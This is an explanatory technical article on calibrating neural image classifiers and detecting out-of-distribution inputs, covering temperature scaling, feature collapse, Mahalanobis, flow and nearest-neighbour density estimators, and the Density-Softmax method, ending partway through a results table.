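# Density-based confidence correction, and what training-data density reveals about out-of-distribution inputs

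## Why classifiers are overconfident far from their training data

A classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one class from a fixed list. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which also give each class a probability. On inputs unlike the training examples, the probability of the chosen class is often far too high. Density-based confidence correction is a family of methods that measure how densely the training examples lie around a new input, usually in the network's internal activations, and lower the confidence where they are sparse.

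### Logits, softmax and confidence

The last layer of a neural network classifier produces one raw score per class, called a logit, which can be any real number. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit, then dividing each result by the sum of these results.

Suppose a network sorts street photographs into cars, buses and trucks, and for one photograph its logits are (6, 2, 0). The exponentials are about 403.4, 7.4 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 411.8, gives probabilities of 0.98, 0.018 and 0.002. The network predicts "car", and its confidence, meaning the probability of the top class, is 0.98.

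The probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits, so logits of (106, 102, 100) would give exactly the same probabilities. They also have to sum to one over the listed classes, which don't include "none of these", so the full 100% for a photograph of a bicycle is still divided among car, bus and truck.

### Calibration and how to measure it

A confidence of 0.98 is useful only if about 98% of the predictions made at that confidence are correct. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) defines a perfectly calibrated classifier as one whose confidence matches its accuracy at every level, so that 80 of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8 are correct. Calibration is a property of a set of predictions, because a single prediction is either right or wrong.

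The usual measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts predictions into bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions. Take 100 predictions and two bins:

- The lower bin holds 40 predictions with an average confidence of 0.70. Of these, 26 are correct, so accuracy is 0.65 and the gap is 0.05.
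- The upper bin holds 60 predictions with an average confidence of 0.95. Of these, 48 are correct, so accuracy is 0.80 and the gap is 0.15.

ECE = (0.4 × 0.05) + (0.6 × 0.15) = 0.02 + 0.09 = 0.11

Guo and colleagues used 15 bins, but the arithmetic is the same. Valdenegro-Toro (2026) points out in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that a low ECE does not by itself make confidence informative. The classifier above is right 74 times in 100. If it gave every prediction a confidence of 0.74, its ECE would be zero, but nobody could use those confidences to pick out the mistakes.

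When Guo and colleagues measured the networks of their day, most had an expected calibration error (ECE) between 4% and 10%. A 110-layer network reached 16.5% on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, while the much older and smaller LeNet had 4.9% on the same data. They attribute the overconfidence to the training objective, which penalises a low probability on the correct class. Once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, training can still reduce the penalty by pushing the probabilities closer to one, so confidence keeps rising when training accuracy can barely improve.

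### Temperature scaling

The standard repair is temperature scaling, which divides every logit by the same positive number T before the softmax. For the logits (6, 2, 0) it works like this:

| Temperature | Logits after division | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (6, 2, 0) | 0.98, 0.02, 0.00 |
| 2 | (3, 1, 0) | 0.84, 0.11, 0.04 |
| 4 | (1.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.63, 0.23, 0.14 |
| very large | close to (0, 0, 0) | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |

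Dividing the logits by a positive temperature preserves their order, so the predicted class and the accuracy stay the same. In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) proved that this is the only linear adjustment of the logits that never changes the predicted class. They also showed that raising the temperature increases the entropy of the probabilities, a measure of how spread out they are.

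A practitioner chooses the temperature T by setting aside labelled examples that the network did not train on and finding the value that maximises the likelihood of their correct labels. This optimisation is easy, and Mattei and Loureiro show that it has a single solution as long as the classifier gets at least one held-out example wrong. If it gets none wrong, the fitted T goes towards zero and the confidence towards one, which is a real risk when the held-out set is small.

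This simple fix works very well. On the CIFAR-100 network above, Guo and colleagues used it to reduce the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%. But the held-out examples come from the same distribution as the training data, and the method applies one temperature to every input, so an input from a completely different distribution gets the same correction as a typical one.

### What happens far from the data

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) gives a mathematical reason to expect overconfidence far from the training data in a large class of networks, those built from ReLU units. A ReLU unit outputs zero when its input is negative and passes a positive input through unchanged.

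1. Fix which units are on and which are off. The whole network is then a linear function plus a constant: the logits equal Vx + a, for some matrix V and vector a.
2. There are finitely many units, so there are finitely many on-off patterns. They cut the space of inputs into finitely many flat-sided, convex regions, each with its own V and a.
3. Pick an input x and multiply it by a growing number α, which moves it outwards along a straight line from the origin. A straight line cannot leave a convex region and come back to it. With only finitely many regions available, the line must enter a last one and stay there.
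4. In that last region the logits are αVx + a. The constant part stops mattering as α grows, and the gaps between the logits grow in proportion to α. Softmax depends only on those gaps, so the confidence approaches 1.

The theorem holds for almost every starting input, on the mild condition that no two rows of V are identical. (Two identical rows would mean two classes whose logits differ only by a constant across the region.)

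Suppose the input with logits (6, 2, 0) already lies in its last region and the constant part is zero. Moving it twice as far out in the same direction doubles the logits to (12, 4, 0) and raises the confidence from 0.98 to 0.9997. A temperature of 2 would bring the confidence back to 0.98, but at four times the original distance it would again be 0.9997. At any fixed temperature, confidence still approaches 1 as the distance grows.

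To measure how far an input must move before a network becomes overconfident, Hein and colleagues scaled up the pixel values of random-noise images until the network reached 99.9% confidence. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes of animals and vehicles) and 28.1 for one trained on SVHN (photographed house numbers). They acknowledge that the theorem does not strictly apply to real images, because pixel values must lie between 0 and 1 and so cannot be scaled up indefinitely. Still, when they forced the scaled noise back into this range, the ordinary networks gave more than 95% confidence to at least 98.7% of the noise images.

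Classifiers are also overconfident, though less severely, on natural photographs of unknown things. The CIFAR-10 network's average confidence fell from 0.95 on its own test images to 0.80 on house numbers. An uninformative answer, which assigns equal probability to all ten classes, would have had a confidence of 0.10.

Some classifiers, such as radial basis function networks, become less confident far from their training data. Each logit in such a network is a weighted sum of bump-shaped functions centred on the training examples. Far from all the examples, these functions approach zero, so the logits do too and the probabilities become nearly equal, as Hein and colleagues also proved. Density-based correction in effect gives an ordinary ReLU network a similar dependence on distance to the training data, which its own formula lacks.

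Many newer architectures contain layer normalisation, which rescales the activations within a layer to a standard mean and spread. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, proved that in infinitely wide, fully trained networks, a single such layer keeps the expected output bounded, however distant the input. In small experiments with ordinary-sized networks, the outputs levelled off outside the training range, while those of networks without the layer continued in a straight line. This work concerns networks that predict a number rather than a class. A classifier with bounded logits can still be overconfident. For example, if its logits stay at (6, 2, 0) far from the training data, its confidence stays at 0.98.

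### Kinds of unfamiliar input

An input is in-distribution if it comes from the same distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different one. Inputs can be OOD in two ways, through covariate shift or semantic shift. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, defines covariate shift as a change in the inputs that doesn't change the relation between input and label. Semantic shift is the appearance of classes that weren't in the training label set. In the street photograph example, if all the training pictures were taken in daytime, a car at night is a covariate shift and a bicycle is a semantic shift. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two as separate axes, so an input can show both shifts at once, as a bicycle at night does. Usage varies, however, and Valdenegro-Toro counts some new classes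 under covariate shift.

The right confidence differs between the two cases. The car at night has a correct label, and the network may well predict it, so its confidence should match its accuracy on night-time pictures. For the bicycle, all three labels are wrong, so any confidence is too high.

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) found in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* that calibration gets worse under covariate shift. They corrupted the CIFAR-10 test images in 16 ways, such as blurring them, at five strengths each. Temperature scaling lowered the median ECE across the corrupted sets from 0.13 to 0.05, but ECE was still 0.18 or more in the worst quarter of the sets. On a dataset of advertising clicks, temperature scaling made the median slightly worse (0.11 against 0.10). Averaging ten separately trained networks worked best on the corrupted images, but took about ten times as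 much computation. Valdenegro-Toro has since reproduced the pattern, with ECE rising as the corruption gets stronger.

How much calibration worsens depends on the model. Tomani, Waseda and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond In-Domain Scenarios*, averaged ECE over clean and corrupted versions of ImageNet, a large photograph collection with 1,000 classes. Temperature scaling lowered the average from 10.5% to 4.5% for a 152-layer convolutional network, but raised it from 3.8% to 4.2% for a vision transformer (a newer design) pre-trained on a larger image collection.

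Semantic shift also comes in degrees. For the street classifier, a tram in daylight is near-OOD because it resembles the training data, while a chest X-ray is far-OOD. Far inputs are generally easier to detect. Hein and colleagues showed how large the difference can be when they retrained their CIFAR-10 network to give every class equal probability on noise images and slightly altered versions of them. Its average confidence on house numbers dropped from 0.80 to 0.26, but it stayed at 0.76 on CIFAR-100, whose photographs look much like those in CIFAR-10 but show different subjects.

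A detector can also rate a familiar class in an unfamiliar style as more unusual than a new class in a familiar style. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) found that leading detectors easily mistook covariate-shifted images of known classes for OOD ones. In the street example, the detector would flag the car at night and might miss the tram.

### Measuring detection: AUROC

Computing calibration error requires correct labels, and none of the three classes is correct for the bicycle. For semantic shift, researchers therefore tend to measure how well a score separates OOD inputs from in-distribution ones, usually with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC equals the probability that the score ranks a random OOD input as stranger than a random in-distribution input, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is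 perfect separation.

Suppose low confidence is used to flag OOD inputs. Three in-distribution inputs have confidences of 0.98, 0.90 and 0.70, and two OOD inputs have confidences of 0.80 and 0.60. The OOD input has the lower confidence in five of the six possible pairs, all except 0.80 against 0.70, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every confidence in the example would leave it at 0.83 but could ruin the calibration, so the two measures need to be reported separately. A classifier can also make many errors despite a respectable AUROC. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network of Hein and colleagues had an AUROC of 0.85 for separating CIFAR-10 images from house numbers. At a confidence threshold low enough to accept 95% of the CIFAR-10 images, it also accepted 78% of the house numbers.

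### The common recipe

Temperature scaling fails on unfamiliar inputs because it uses the same temperature for every input. Density-based methods vary the correction by input, and nearly all of them do so in three steps.

1. Compute features. Run the input through the network and keep the vector of internal activations, usually from the last hidden layer.
2. Estimate the training-data density at that point, in other words how concentrated the training examples' features are around it. The result is a density score, which may be a true likelihood or something simpler, such as the distance to the nearest stored examples.
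3. Let that score change the output. Density-Softmax multiplies the logits by a likelihood, and Density-Aware Calibration, the method of Tomani and colleagues, divides them by a temperature that grows with the distance to training examples.

The two operations in the third step are similar, since multiplying the logits by 0.5 is the same as dividing them by a temperature of 2. Tomani and colleagues justify the step by arguing that a network has little basis for a reliable prediction on an input with few or no training examples around it. Two photographs with the same logits (6, 2, 0) can therefore get different confidences. One in a dense region, where the factor is 1, gets 0.98, and one in a sparse region, where the factor is 0.5, gets 0.84.

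## Choosing the features and the density estimator

The common recipe leaves open which space to measure density in and which estimator to use there. The choice of space comes first, because no estimator can distinguish two inputs that map to the same point in that space.

### Pixels, the last hidden layer or several layers

Pixels keep all the information in the image, and a density model fitted to them does not depend on the classifier. However, even a small CIFAR photograph has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 pixel values, and the distance between two sets of pixel values is a poor guide to content. Moving a car a few pixels to the left can change the values more than replacing it with a van. Normalizing flows, neural networks that estimate a density, also detect OOD images poorly when fitted to raw pixels. In *GPify*, Kristoffersson Lind, Triebel and Krüger (2026) cite earlier experiments in which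 the flows mostly learned simple correspondences between pixels, and fit their own flows to a trained network's features instead.

The usual choice of features is the activations of the last hidden layer. The classifier already computes them, and there are relatively few. The networks that Bui and Liu (2024) used in *Density-Softmax* have 640 for CIFAR and 2,048 for ImageNet. Training also tends to bring inputs of the same class close together in this layer. However, the layer may keep little information beyond what the network needed to tell the training classes apart.

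Earlier layers keep more information about texture, colour and sharpness, which can help with shifts such as blur. But using several layers requires an estimator for each layer and a rule for combining the scores. The original Mahalanobis method used both lower and upper layers. According to *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025), researchers have since moved to using only the last hidden layer. Density-Aware Calibration still combines several layers, though.

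### Feature collapse

Suppose each input is a pair of numbers (x₁, x₂), the two classes differ only in x₁, and every training example has x₂ between −1 and 1. A network can classify perfectly with the single feature f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. The inputs (3, 100) and (3, 0) then have the same feature value, so every density estimator fitted to that feature gives them the same score, even though (3, 100) is far from the training data.

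Researchers call this feature collapse. The training objective rewards a network for separating the classes but does not penalize it for discarding other information. A classifier of street objects that relies on outlines might therefore give a garden shed nearly the same features as a truck.

In *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021) trained a network on two clusters of points in a plane, then passed a grid of unrelated points through it. The network mapped the plane onto a single line, and one marked point that had been outside both clusters ended up in the middle of a class.

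They also tested image classifiers whose last layer is a Gaussian process, which makes predictions less certain as an input's features move away from those of the training examples. Two such classifiers, trained on CIFAR-10 without any constraint on their features, distinguished CIFAR-10 images from house numbers with AUROCs of 0.498 and 0.876. With constraints, the AUROCs were 0.959 and 0.958. The comparison somewhat overstates the effect of the constraints, because the unconstrained classifiers also used an older network design that was about two percentage points less accurate.

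### Constraints that are meant to prevent collapse

To rule out collapse, distances between features have to keep some relation to distances between inputs. The bi-Lipschitz condition sets a limit on each side. For every pair of inputs x and x′,

L₁ · ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L₂ · ‖x − x′‖, where 0 < L₁ ≤ L₂.

The upper bound makes the features smooth, so a small change in the input cannot change them much. The lower bound makes them sensitive, so different inputs must have different features. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) notes that only the lower bound prevents collapse. For example, the feature f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ never increases a distance, so it meets the upper bound with L₂ = 1 even though it discards x₂. A network that maps every input to the same point also meets the upper bound.

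**The gradient penalty** adds a term to the training loss:

λ (‖∇f(x)‖ − 1)²

Here ∇f(x) is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the features with respect to the input. Its norm is the largest factor by which the network stretches a small step away from x. The two-sided penalty discourages norms below 1 as well as above 1, but it doesn't supply the missing lower bound, because the norm measures the stretch only in the direction where it is largest. For f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, the Jacobian is (1, 0) and its norm is 1, so the penalty is zero even though f ignores x₂.

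Density-Softmax uses this penalty, and Bui and Liu aim only for the upper bound, with a constant of 1. They concede in their appendix that the method guarantees distance awareness only in feature space, not in input space. They also estimated an upper bound on their CIFAR-10 network's Lipschitz constant, the smallest L₂ that satisfies the condition. Their estimate was about 4.5 million without the penalty and about 2.8 million with it. Such estimates are loose, so the true constant may be much lower, but these figures don't show that it is close to 1.

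The penalty improved calibration in their experiments. Average ECE on corrupted CIFAR-10 images fell from 0.086 without it to 0.060 with λ = 0.0001 and 0.039 with λ = 1, although λ = 1 also reduced accuracy on clean images from 96.1% to 95.0%. This comparison tested covariate shift, using corrupted images, but did not include new classes, where collapse would do the most harm.

**Spectral normalisation** rescales each layer's weights to limit how much the layer can stretch a vector. By itself this is another upper bound. It gives a lower bound only when combined with residual connections, which add a block's input to its output, so that f(x) = x + g(x). Suppose normalisation ensures that g multiplies distances by at most c, with c below 1. If two inputs are a distance D apart, adding g changes the distance between them by at most cD, so their outputs are between (1 − c)D and (1 + c)D apart.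 With c = 0.5, two inputs at a distance of 10 end up between 5 and 15 apart.

This guarantee weakens quickly with depth, because the bounds multiply. After twelve blocks with c = 0.5, the lower bound is 0.5¹², or about 1/4,000 of the original distance. Smith, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?*, identified two more serious gaps between the argument and practice:

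- Most methods of this kind work better with c above 1, where the lower bound disappears.
- Image classifiers reduce the number of dimensions, and no function from a larger number of dimensions to a smaller one can be bi-Lipschitz.

The second gap is easiest to explain with the Jacobian. If a network turns 3,072 pixel values into 640 features, then at any image there are at least 2,432 independent directions in which a tiny step barely changes the features. Many such steps lead to a distant image with nearly the same features, and Smith and colleagues used this to build a procedure for finding collapsed pairs.

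Smith and colleagues argue that spectral normalisation still helps because residual blocks preserve differences in the coarse, low-frequency content of images, which also survives the reduction in resolution. Their proof requires the difference between two images to be mostly coarse, and to remain so at every layer before a reduction. They doubt that anyone can prove this for a whole network without further assumptions.

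Batch normalisation, a standard layer that rescales activations, can also undo the upper bound. van Amersfoort and colleagues found that these layers stretched some channels in trained networks by a factor of up to about 12, so they constrained them too. Reversible networks, which never reduce the number of dimensions, can guarantee both bounds, but they need much more memory and are difficult to train.

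It's also debatable whether a network should preserve input distances at all. The constraint needs a measure of distance between inputs. For images that is usually pixel distance, and its weakness was one reason for moving to features. Preserving irrelevant detail can also hurt performance. *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) reports that forcing a network trained on handwritten digits to encode colour made it perform worse on coloured digits. The paper also found that bi-Lipschitz constraints reduce collapse, mostly because of the residual connections, while training the network to reconstruct its input did not prevent collapse.

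A residual network with spectral normalisation is therefore a sensible default when training a classifier from scratch, though not a guarantee. Someone using a pretrained network can't add these constraints without retraining, so they have to rely on its existing residual connections and on tests with unfamiliar inputs.

### Class-wise Gaussians and Mahalanobis distance

The simplest of the common estimators treats each class as a Gaussian cloud of features. Write z for an input's feature vector. Fitting takes two steps:

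1. For each class c, average the features of its training examples to get the class mean μ_c.
2. Subtract from every training example the mean of its class, and compute one covariance matrix S from the results. S describes how much the features vary in each direction, and all classes share it.

The squared Mahalanobis distance from z to class c is

d_c(z) = (z − μ_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − μ_c),

and the density score is the smallest of these distances over all classes. With a single feature, d_c is just the squared number of standard deviations between z and the class mean. The logarithm of the class's Gaussian density equals a constant minus half of d_c, so a larger distance means a lower density.

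The method assumes that the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution and that all classes have the same covariance. Sharing the covariance matrix is partly necessary because the distance is computed from its inverse, and a matrix estimated from fewer examples than dimensions has no inverse. ImageNet has only about 1,300 training images per class, so with 2,048 features the distance would be undefined if each class had its own matrix.

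The Gaussian assumption also implies that, in high dimensions, the feature vectors of one class should all have nearly the same length, because the random variations in hundreds of features largely average out. Müller and Hein found that in many networks the lengths vary far more, both within classes and between them. In one such network, a transformer called SwinV2, inputs with short feature vectors got small Mahalanobis distances whether they were in-distribution or not. Single-colour images often produce weak activations and hence short vectors, so the method can wrongly classify them as in-distribution.

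Müller and Hein's remedy is to divide every feature vector by its own length, z / ‖z‖, before computing the means, the covariance and the distances. Across 44 ImageNet classifiers, this lowered the average false positive rate from 42.5% to 34.9%. The false positive rate here is the share of OOD inputs that a detector accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs. Normalisation also reduced the number of synthetic image sets that the SwinV2 detector failed from ten out of 17 to none, where failing a set means accepting at least 10% of its simple synthetic images.

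Normalisation made three of the 44 classifiers slightly worse. Two of these were vision transformers trained with a particular mix of augmentation and regularisation, and their feature lengths already behaved as expected for Gaussian features. Plotting feature lengths by class is therefore a good way to predict whether normalisation will help.

Another variant, the relative Mahalanobis distance, subtracts the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all classes together. This is meant to help with near-OOD inputs by cancelling variation that all the classes share. In the same tests it averaged 41.8%, or 38.9% with normalised features, so normalising helped more than subtracting did.

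### Normalizing flows

A normalizing flow can represent shapes that a Gaussian cannot. It is an invertible function that turns a feature vector z into a vector u of the same size, and training adjusts it until the u vectors of the training examples look like draws from a standard Gaussian. The density of z then follows from the change-of-variables formula:

p(z) = p_u(u) · |det(∂u/∂z)|

The first factor is the standard Gaussian density at u. The second is the absolute value of the determinant of the matrix of derivatives, which measures how much the function expands or shrinks a small volume around z. If u = z/2 in one dimension, the function shrinks an interval of length 2 to length 1. The same probability covers twice the length in z, so the density at z is half the density at u.

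For an ordinary neural network, the inverse may not exist and the determinant is usually too expensive to compute. Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues use coupling layers, which avoid both problems:

1. Split z into two halves, z₁ and z₂.
2. Feed z₂ to two small networks, which produce a vector of scales α(z₂) and a vector of shifts β(z₂).
3. Replace z₁ with z₁′ = z₁ · α(z₂) + β(z₂), multiplying element by element, and leave z₂ as it is.
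4. Compute the determinant, which is simply the product of the scales.
5. In the next layer, swap the roles of the two halves.

The layer is easy to invert. It leaves z₂ unchanged, so we can recompute the same scales α(z₂) and shifts β(z₂) and recover z₁ = (z₁′ − β(z₂)) / α(z₂), as long as no scale is zero.

If z = (3, 1) and the small networks give a scale of 0.5 and a shift of −1 when z₂ = 1, then z₁′ = 3 × 0.5 − 1 = 0.5, so u = (0.5, 1). The standard Gaussian density at that point is about 0.085, and multiplying it by the determinant, 0.5, gives p(z) ≈ 0.043.

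Training a flow maximises the log density of the training examples. Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues stacked ten coupling layers, while the small networks inside Bui and Liu's flow have layers of 16 units. Flows assume little about the shape of the distribution, but their density estimates depend on the architecture and on how well training went. The training examples also do little to constrain those estimates in regions far from the data.

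High dimensions also make the likelihood awkward to use. Suppose the features follow a standard Gaussian in 640 dimensions, and the flow has learned this perfectly. The log density is then a constant minus half the squared length of z. Across in-distribution examples, the squared length averages 640 with a standard deviation of about 36, so two examples one standard deviation apart differ by about 18 in log density, or a factor of about 60 million in density, although neither is unusual. A method that uses the likelihood in a confidence formula has to rescale it first.

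### Nearest-neighbour distance

Another option is to fit no distribution at all. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, store the normalised features of all the training examples. For a new input with normalised features z, they sort the stored examples by distance and take the distance to the k-th closest:

r_k(z) = ‖z − z₍k₎‖

A large r_k means that training examples are sparse around z. A small k makes the score depend on a few stray examples, while a large k hides local variation in density. The experiments used k = 50 for CIFAR-10 and k = 200 for CIFAR-100, chosen from values between 1 and 5,000.

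The connection with density is that a ball of radius r_k around z holds k of the n stored examples. Dividing the share k/n by the volume of the ball gives an estimate of the density:

p(z) ≈ k / (n · V · r_kᵈ)

Here d is the number of dimensions and V is the volume of a ball of radius 1. In 640 dimensions, increasing r_k by 1% divides this estimate by nearly 600. Practical methods therefore use the distance itself, which ranks inputs in the same order.

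The method assumes that inputs with nearby features are similar, but it doesn't assume any particular shape for the classes. Sun and colleagues ran a statistical test on the features of each class and rejected the Gaussian assumption every time. With thousands of examples, though, such a test also detects deviations too small to matter, so these rejections are weaker evidence than they seem.

Nearest-neighbour methods also have problems in high dimensions, because distances between random points become almost equal. For points drawn from a standard Gaussian in 640 dimensions, nearly all pairwise distances lie between 33 and 39, so the nearest neighbour is hardly closer than any other point. Real features avoid this problem to the extent that training has packed each class into a tight cluster. Sun and colleagues found that distances between a standard classifier's raw features worked poorly,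 and that good results depended on normalised features and compact clusters.

Storage grows with the training set. At 2,048 numbers per image, the features of ImageNet's roughly 1.3 million training images take up about 10 gigabytes. Search is less of an obstacle, since approximate methods can find neighbours among billions of vectors in milliseconds.

### An example in which the estimators disagree

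Suppose a network has two features, and the training examples of the class "car" form two groups of four, perhaps cars seen from the front and cars seen from the side:

- Front views: (−5, 0), (−3, 0), (−4, 1), (−4, −1)
- Side views: (3, 0), (5, 0), (4, 1), (4, −1)

Of two new inputs, A lies at (0, 0), in the gap between the groups, and B lies at (4, 2), just above the side views. The features stay unnormalised here to keep the arithmetic simple.

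The class Gaussian has mean (0, 0), variances 16.5 and 0.5, and zero covariance between the two features. The squared Mahalanobis distance is 0 for A, the lowest possible value, and 4²/16.5 + 2²/0.5 ≈ 9.0 for B.

With k = 2 nearest neighbours, the two closest examples to A are both 3 away, so r₂ = 3. For B, the closest example is 1 away and the second closest is √5 away, so r₂ = √5 ≈ 2.24.

The example flow is a single coupling layer that rescales the first feature according to the second. The best scale is 1/√17 when the second feature is 0, and 1/4 when it is 1 or −1. We assume that the scale is also 1/4 at B, where no examples determine it. The table also includes one of the training examples for comparison.

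| Input | Squared Mahalanobis distance | Density from one-layer flow | Distance to second neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, in the gap | 0 | 0.039 | 3.00 |
| B, above the side views | 9.0 | 0.003 | 2.24 |
| Training example (4, 1) | 3.0 | 0.015 | 1.41 |

The Gaussian and the simple flow both assign A a higher density than an actual training example, and B the lowest density of the three. By nearest-neighbour distance, however, A is the most unusual. A flow with more layers could lower the density in the gap, but it could never split the distribution into two fully separate parts, because a continuous invertible function always maps a connected region to another connected region.

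The eight examples can't show which answer is right, because that depends on what A is. If A is a car seen from an angle that happened to be missing from the training set, the Gaussian has filled in the gap sensibly, but if A is a bicycle, the nearest-neighbour score is the useful one.

### Comparisons on real features

On real networks, the ranking of the methods depends on both the classifier and the OOD data. Sun and colleagues compared nearest neighbours with Mahalanobis distance on one CIFAR-10 classifier. Nearest neighbours had the lower average false positive rate across five OOD datasets (29% against 38%). But Mahalanobis distance did far better on house numbers (9% against 28%) and far worse on photographs of places (84% against 48%).

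Müller and Hein found the opposite ranking at larger scale. Over their 44 ImageNet classifiers, nearest neighbours averaged 48.9%, ordinary Mahalanobis distance 42.5%, and the normalised version 34.9%. The normalised version beat nearest neighbours on all 44. Some of the advantage that Sun and colleagues saw may have come from normalisation, which is part of their method but not of the original Mahalanobis method. But normalisation can't explain all of it. When they trained the classifier with a contrastive loss, which pulls examples of the same class together, nearest neighbours still outperformed a Mahalanobis method that also normalises its features by 11% to 17%.

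Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues compared flows with nearest neighbours on four classifiers trained on 100 ImageNet classes, using 50 other classes as OOD data. Flows had the higher AUROC on all four, including 0.76 against 0.64 on a vision transformer. On a 34-layer residual network, nearest neighbours scored only 0.25, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing, which means that OOD inputs were usually closer to the training data than inputs from the known classes. A reversal this large suggests a peculiarity of that network or of the set-up, so it would be rash to generalise from it.

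Mahalanobis distance on normalised features is a good starting point because it takes little compute and has no settings to tune. Nearest neighbours are worth trying when classes have several separate clusters, and a normalising flow is worth trying when the correction needs an actual likelihood.

### Which data to fit on

Bui and Liu fit their estimator to the features of the classifier's own training examples, which are plentiful. In preliminary tests, however, Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues consistently got their best flows from examples that the classifier had not trained on. They suspect that some overfitting gives the training examples an unrepresentative distribution of features, but they have not tested this.

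If they are right, the problem should affect the other estimators too. A network that has fitted its training photographs very closely may place them nearer to their class means than it places new photographs of the same kind. A density estimate based on the training photographs would then rate ordinary new inputs as slightly unusual, and the correction would needlessly lower the network's confidence in its predictions for them. Comparing the density scores of training examples with those of held-out in-distribution examples shows whether this is happening.

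But held-out data are scarce. Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues had 127,478 training images but fitted their flows to 4,000 held-out ones, about 40 per class. A nearest-neighbour estimator with k = 50 would fail on so few, because the fiftieth neighbour of any input would usually have to come from a different class. A compromise is to fit the estimator to the plentiful training features and use held-out examples only to set the threshold or scale of the score, which takes far fewer examples. The images used to measure the final result should be separate from both sets, and Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues kept back 1,000 for this.

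## Density-Softmax: multiplying the logits by a likelihood

A density score has no effect until something connects it to the prediction. Density-Softmax, which Bui and Liu presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2024, connects the two by multiplication. Write z = f(x) for the features of an input, g(z) for its logits, and p(z) for the likelihood that a normalizing flow gives the features, rescaled so that it is at most 1 on the training data. The predicted probabilities are

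softmax(p(z) · g(z)).

A multiplier of 1 leaves the prediction alone. As the multiplier approaches 0, all the logits do too, and the classes become equally likely.

### The algorithm

1. **Train the network.** The loss is the usual penalty for giving the correct class a low probability, plus the gradient penalty λ(‖∇f(x)‖ − 1)². Training takes 200 passes over the data on CIFAR and 90 on ImageNet.
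2. **Fit the flow.** Freeze the network up to its last hidden layer, compute the features of all the training examples, and fit a normalizing flow to them by maximum likelihood (50 passes on CIFAR, 10 on ImageNet).
3. **Rescale the likelihood.** Find the highest likelihood that the flow gives any training example, and divide every likelihood by it from then on.
4. **Refit the last layer.** Keep the features and the flow fixed, and continue training g on the same examples, with the multiplier now in the formula. The loss for an example with correct class y is −log softmax(p(z) · g(z))_y. This takes ten passes on CIFAR and two on ImageNet.
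5. **Predict.** Run the input through the network once, run its features through the flow, multiply the logits by the rescaled likelihood, and apply softmax.

The procedure uses no OOD examples and no held-out calibration set. It adds little time to each prediction because the flow is small and the network runs only once.

For the street photograph with logits (6, 2, 0), three different multipliers give these results:

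| Multiplier p(z) | Logits after multiplication | Probabilities | Equivalent temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (6, 2, 0) | 0.98, 0.02, 0.00 | 1 |
| 0.5 | (3, 1, 0) | 0.84, 0.11, 0.04 | 2 |
| 0.05 | (0.3, 0.1, 0) | 0.39, 0.32, 0.29 | 20 |

As with temperature scaling, the predicted class stays the same in every row. Refitting the last layer can change the predicted class, though, so the finished classifier's accuracy may differ from the original's.

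Refitting the last layer also roughly cancels the average multiplier, so an input's confidence falls when its likelihood is well below that of typical training examples. Suppose a typical training photograph has a multiplier of 0.5. Without the refit, the network would be underconfident on its training data. The refit would correct this by enlarging the last layer's weights. If it doubled the logits to (12, 4, 0), the multiplier would bring them back to (6, 2, 0) and the confidence to 0.98. A photograph in a sparse region, with the same enlarged logits but a multiplier of 0.05, would end up with (0.6, 0.2, 0) and a confidence of 0.45.

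Density-Softmax may give a photograph low confidence because it is ambiguous, such as a van that could pass for a small truck, or because it lies in a sparse region. Bui and Liu note that a user can separate the two without running the network again, by using the softmax without the multiplier to measure ambiguity and the likelihood to measure unfamiliarity. If the refit has enlarged the logits, however, the softmax without the multiplier will give too high a confidence, such as 0.9997 for logits of (12, 4, 0). It is safer to measure ambiguity with a saved copy of the original last layer.

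### Results on corrupted images

The main experiments used a 28-layer residual network for CIFAR and a 50-layer one for ImageNet, with results averaged over ten training runs. The corrupted test sets apply at least 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur and noise, at five strengths each. The table gives the ECE on the clean test set, then on the corrupted ones. Three of the competing methods appear in it:

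- a deep ensemble, which averages the predictions of four separately trained networks
- Rank-1 BNN, which averages predictions over random variations of a network's weights
- SNGP, which combines spectral normalisation with a Gaussian process as the last layer

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.023 / 0.153 | 0.086 / 0.239 | 0.032 / 0.103 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.010 / 0.087 | 0.021 / 0.138 | 0.017 / 0.047 |
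| Rank-1 BNN | 0.008 / 0.080 | 0.018 / 0.117 | 0.017 / 0.054 |
| SNGP | 0.007 / 0.078 | 0.020 / 0.092 | 0.013 / 0.045 |
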